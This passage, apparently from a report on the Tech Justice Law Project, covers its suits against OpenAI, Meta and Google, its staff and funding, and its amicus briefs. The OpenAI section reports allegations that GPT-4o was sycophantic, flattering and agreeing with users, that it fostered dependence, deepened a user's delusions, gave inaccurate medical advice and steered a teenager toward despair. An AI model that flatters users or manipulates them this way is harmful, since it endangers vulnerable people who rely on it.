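All seven suits concern GPT-4o, a version of the model behind ChatGPT. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released it too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have challenged them. Their lawyers say in the petition that other design choices fostered dependence, such as a memory that stored intimate details and replies that prompted users to keep talking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, rightly warns that the petition is "a partisan presentation". OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, but that doesn't end the suits, which are about harm the model had allegedly already done.

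The petition asked the California courts to put the cases before one judge. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026 and added suits by other plaintiffs, bringing the total to twelve. They remain separate lawsuits, but one judge can now manage the evidence and rule on questions they share. Murphy paused all twelve until that judge was in place, which also delayed any early challenge by OpenAI to the claims.

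### The filings of 2026

On 11 June, TJLP, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the firm Susman Godfrey sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on behalf of Kristie Carrier, a Canadian mother whose daughter had died by suicide. According to Tech Justice Law's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI*, the suit seeks compensation and an injunction (a court order) requiring OpenAI to switch on a range of safeguards by default. On 1 July, TJLP and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed another suit in San Francisco, on behalf of Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt. Lines has bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

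That summer, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in a California state court over a different kind of harm, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often in spiritual language, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Tech Justice Law lists *Rolling Stone*'s 17 August report on the case among its updates, which suggests that TJLP is involved but does not establish its role.

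On 14 October, TJLP and its co-counsel filed four suits in San Francisco, the largest batch of the year. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count about a dozen earlier complaints by TJLP and its partners against OpenAI. TJLP and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent the family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. The family alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. TJLP brought two more of the suits with the firm McKool Smith on behalf of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege months of manipulation that ended in psychosis. Tech Justice Law (2026) says both are recovering. James Gates brought the fourth suit.

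By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August, with restrictions on conversations about suicide, self-harm and romance. Jain published a statement in response on 14 September. The Habib complaint, a month later, suggests why such a product would not satisfy TJLP. According to Tech Justice Law, the complaint argues that OpenAI has not built in enough protection, and that a teenager's mind is too immature for a product designed to maximise engagement. Habib's father went further and asked, "So what is the purpose of engaging with children?" A filter for dangerous topics might well miss conversations that start as philosophy. A version for teenagers would also not have helped the adults who make up most of the November 2025 plaintiffs.

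TJLP used to press these arguments more or less alone, but states are now suing too. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight state attorneys general sued it in their own courts on the same day in October. The eight mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, so their cases depend less on whether a chatbot is a product.

That question could still seriously damage TJLP's suits. In the coordinated cases, OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says this would be "dispositive" if a court agreed. Such a ruling would probably end the strict liability claims, but the plaintiffs have also pleaded negligence, which does not require a product. Conway let Garcia's negligence claim proceed because the companies had allegedly released something that created a foreseeable risk they could control. The same article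 also says that a design defect claim normally identifies a flaw and a feasible alternative, but engineers often cannot trace a language model's reply to particular programming. The plaintiffs' focus on features such as memory and sycophancy may avoid this problem, since a company can adjust those features without explaining every sentence the model produces.

The First Amendment question is open too. OpenAI is relying on that defence in a federal case over a mass shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow is contesting it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. By early December 2026, there were no reports of a ruling on either question in the San Francisco cases, or of a trial date.

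## How is it staffed, governed and paid for, and what else does it do?

TJLP had a team of seven in October 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's staff page. Besides Jain, they were a managing director, a litigation counsel, an operations director, a legal assistant, a legal fellow and a communications consultant. Four of them had trained as lawyers, including the fellow, Juvaria Shahid, a former software engineer who graduated from Harvard Law School in May 2026.

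The managing director, Sarah Kay Wiley, is a lawyer who specialises in how technology companies make money, and came from Check My Ads, a digital advertising watchdog. The litigation counsel, Tiffany Gillis Brown, used to co-lead a working group on AI in the civil rights division of the US Department of Justice. Melanie Pinkert, who runs operations, has done similar work for nonprofits for more than 25 years.

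At least one experienced lawyer seems to have left in 2026. Melodi Dinçer, who worked with Jain on the Design Code brief, was TJLP's senior staff attorney in January and co-wrote a report for it in May, but was not on the October page. Madeline Batt had also gone, but her post had probably just ended, since Tech Policy Press' *Madeline Batt* describes her as the fellow for 2025–26. That left three lawyers above fellow level.

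The board of directors, which is legally responsible for the organisation, has three members, none of them on the staff. The chair is Melanie Sloan, a partner at Summer Strategies and an adviser to the watchdog American Oversight. The treasurer is Adam Hollander, a partner at the firm Slarskey, and the secretary is Laura Bingham, who directs a law and technology institute at Temple University.

TJLP also has a six-member advisory board. Carrie Goldberg, Peter Romer-Friedman and Linda Singer are practising lawyers who represent plaintiffs. The others are the barrister Susie Alegre, the law professor Olivier Sylvain and Ravi Iyer, who runs the Neely Center, a technology ethics centre at the University of Southern California. None of the three plaintiffs' lawyers' firms is among TJLP's partners in the chatbot suits, so TJLP evidently doesn't use the board just to find co-counsel.

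### How seven people bring so many lawsuits

TJLP shares its cases with law firms, most of them much bigger than it is. It filed its newest suit, a class action against Google, with three partners in Marshall, Texas, on 1 December 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). One partner, McKool Smith, has more than 130 trial lawyers and an office in Marshall. The other two are the EdTech Law Center, which specialises in suing companies that sell technology to schools, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which specialises in product liability claims.

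*Parents sue Google to force Gemini out of US classrooms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the four want a court to make Google switch off the AI features in its education products, which more than 150 million students use worldwide. They accuse Google of coercing schools by announcing that schools will lose access to Google Search if they disable its AI for students. Jain sees the lawsuit "fundamentally, as a civil rights case".

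It is harder to find out which lawyers do which work. Katherine Aizpuru of the firm Tycko & Zavareei signed Consumer Federation of America's *Class Action Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), from a suit against Meta in Washington. Jain and Wiley are listed below her as co-counsel, with a note that they were still waiting for the court's permission to take part, which lawyers from elsewhere need. So TJLP needed a local firm to file the case, even though its address is in Washington. The signature doesn't show who wrote the complaint.

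The division of costs and fees is also unclear. Plaintiffs' firms in injury cases usually pay the expenses and take a share of whatever the client wins. That arrangement would explain how TJLP can afford so many suits, but its announcements don't give the terms. In the Meta case, the lawyers have asked the court to make Meta pay their fees. In the Google case, they are asking for court orders rather than damages, so there may be no payout to share. TJLP tells donors that their gifts help to bring cases, so it must bear some of the cost itself.

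Under this arrangement, TJLP can bring a large case only if a firm agrees to join, and a firm that is paying the expenses will want a reasonable chance of recovering them. The Garcia case suggests that this limit can be overcome, since the Social Media Victims Law Center took it on after other lawyers had refused.

### Independence and money

TJLP is now a charity in its own right. In April 2025 its *Donate Now* page still called it "a legal initiative of Campaign for Accountability", so gifts went to that parent charity. By October 2026 TJLP had its own board, and in late November it gave donors its own tax number and described itself as a registered 501(c)(3), the status that makes gifts tax-deductible.

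The separation therefore happened during those eighteen months. It may have coincided with the change of name. On Tech Justice Law's *News* page, the statements from January 2026 use the old name and one from 16 March uses the new one. But an organisation can change its name without changing its legal status. Campaign for Accountability's *About Us* page did not mention TJLP in February 2026, but this is weak evidence because the page is out of date. The latest event in its list of projects is from March 2020, three years before TJLP existed. It is also unclear what the two organisations agreed about money and staff when they parted.

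TJLP refuses money from technology companies, their foundations and their trade associations. It relies on individual donors and philanthropic foundations, according to its donation page, which names none of them and gives no budget. The policy rules out the most obvious conflict of interest but, as worded, would still allow a grant from the private foundation of someone who made a fortune in technology.

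The parent charity's finances are better documented, but they show little about TJLP's. Grantable's *Campaign for Accountability Inc*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists 26 grants worth $4.4 million between 2020 and 2024. Several were for the Tech Transparency Project, another of the charity's initiatives, and none names TJLP. A $300,000 grant in 2024 from Reset Tech, where Jain worked before founding TJLP, could have been for either project. Its stated purpose, which the database cuts short, begins with research and what looks like "investigations". That fits the Tech Transparency Project, which investigates technology companies, at least as well as it fits TJLP. Some of the general grants may also have paid for TJLP's work, but the filings don't show how much.

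The project's finances should become clearer, because most American charities have to file an annual return showing their income, spending and senior salaries, which the public can read, usually after a long delay. The public version normally leaves out donors' names, but private foundations have to list their grants in their own returns.

### Suing Meta over scam advertisements

TJLP's largest case outside AI concerns fraud on Facebook. On 21 April 2026, TJLP and Tycko & Zavareei sued Meta in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America, an association of more than 200 nonprofit groups. They want to represent everyone in the District who had a Facebook account during the period for which the law allows claims.

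The lawyers are using the District's consumer protection statute, which lets a public interest organisation sue on behalf of consumers as a group. It also prohibits deceptive practices whether or not anyone was deceived or harmed. The lawyers could therefore file without finding a Facebook user who had lost money and tracing the loss to a particular advertisement.

Most of the evidence comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters had reported on. According to the complaint, Meta projected in 2024 that about 10% of its annual revenue, some $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Even when its systems estimated a chance as high as 95% that an advertiser was running scams, Meta charged the advertiser more instead of removing the ads. It also barred the team that vetted advertisers from doing anything that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue. In 2023, Meta's own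 safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports.

Meta told reporters that the allegations "misrepresent" its work and that it would fight the suit, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer group sues Meta over alleged failure to curb scam ads*.

At least one of the complaint's comparisons is doubtful. Meta said it removed more than 134 million scam advertisements in 2025. The lawyers answer that this is less than 1% of the total, because Meta directs 15 billion "higher risk" ones at its users every day. But the 15 billion probably counts each time someone was shown such an advertisement, while the 134 million counts separate advertisements. One advertisement in the complaint's appendix reached over a million people. The documents about pricing and the 0.15% limit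 are much stronger evidence, because they concern choices Meta made after it identified the risk.

The legal theory, like the one Jain took from her years at Avaaz, avoids arguing over individual posts. Three of the four claims are about Meta's own conduct. It told users that it "aggressively fights fraud and scams" and left out what it was earning from the scams. Section 230 should be a weaker defence against these claims. The fourth claim, that Meta's practices are unfair, depends more on the scam advertisements themselves and looks more vulnerable to that defence.

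The suit seeks triple damages or $1,500 per violation, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages and an injunction against misleading the District's residents. The complaint puts the class in the tens of thousands. If the court found one violation for each of 50,000 members, damages at $1,500 per violation would total $75 million, or about 0.15% of Meta's $51.2 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025. That would not hurt Meta much, so the injunction probably matters more.

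### What should a court order?

TJLP has worked on that problem more generally. In May 2026 it published a guide with the Neely Center and the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which connects researchers with technology policy. The guide is for lawyers and judges. Four of its eight authors were from TJLP, and a fifth, Iyer, is on TJLP's advisory board.

*Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviews nearly 100 remedies from earlier cases, including settlements with tobacco companies and Federal Trade Commission orders. It concludes that damages alone rarely change a company's behavior, especially if the company can easily afford them, and that courts should also order changes to its conduct.

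The guide sorts such orders into three groups and recommends combining them. Some prevent harm, for example by banning an unsafe feature or giving minors safer default settings. Others help users deal with harm, such as by requiring a reporting system with reply deadlines. The rest change how the company is run. A court might appoint an outside monitor with the power to audit the company, or require it to keep some users on a version without new features so that researchers can measure their effects. The guide also warns against some popular remedies, such as staff training on its own or asking users to consent to targeted uses of their data.

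The advice is plausible, but a review of past orders can't establish what would work on chatbots, because courts have hardly ordered anything for them yet. TJLP also represents plaintiffs who would benefit from broad orders, which the guide discloses. Defendants would no doubt discuss the cost more than the guide does.

The guide and TJLP's tracker of technology lawsuits and regulatory actions come closest to the shared resources for litigators promised in the 2023 plan. TJLP runs the tracker with Georgetown University. It mainly covers US federal cases, with some from state and foreign courts. TJLP's interns and Georgetown students keep it up to date, according to Tech Justice Law's *Announcing the TRAL Tracker (Tech Related Actions and Litigation)*. Their work on it also serves the aim of bringing students into the field.

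### Human rights and the network of litigators

TJLP's plan for a network of litigators now extends beyond the United States. In December 2025 it reported that it had co-hosted a meeting in Cape Town, where Jain used to teach, for people working on technology lawsuits in different countries. It intends the meeting to be the first of an annual series. Tech Justice Law's *Defending Human Rights and Promoting Transnational Solidarity* gives the meeting's purpose as coordinating strategy, building a network and sharing knowledge across borders. In the United States, TJLP is building a similar network of litigators, researchers and legal scholars with the Knight-Georgetown Institute and the Neely Center.

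TJLP also still writes amicus briefs, and by May 2026 it had written or helped to organise more than two dozen. The most prominent recent ones concern a lawsuit by Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, against the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had set limits on the military's use of Claude, including a "red line" against fully autonomous lethal warfare, and the department had designated the company a "supply chain risk".

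On 16 March, TJLP and other human rights groups asked the court to consider what large technology companies' products do to civilians in war. They also criticised Anthropic because they thought its red line did not cover other unlawful conduct. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin blocked the department from punishing the company, and TJLP supported the decision. That summer, TJLP filed a brief in support of neither party. Its partners included the Center for Constitutional Rights, whose lawyers had worked with Jain on the Guantanamo case. Anthropic and the government had little reason to discuss harm to civilians, so the groups could at least raise it with the judge.

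Some of TJLP's human rights work happens outside court. According to Tech Justice Law's *Defending Human Rights and Promoting Transnational Solidarity*, TJLP and two other groups sent Google's leaders a letter in May 2026 warning that the company might be liable for facilitating genocide and war crimes in Gaza. That August, Gillis Brown testified before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights about holding digital platforms accountable.

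A brief from November 2026 is closer to the founders' hope of changing how judges think about free speech. Monroe Township, New Jersey, had banned data centres, and a construction company, Hexa Builders, argued that the ban violated the First Amendment. Tech Justice Law (2026) argued that residents had used their own freedom of speech to oppose data centres, but "Hexa Builders' bricks do not have that same right." It urged the federal court to reject the company's argument and leave land-use decisions to the township.
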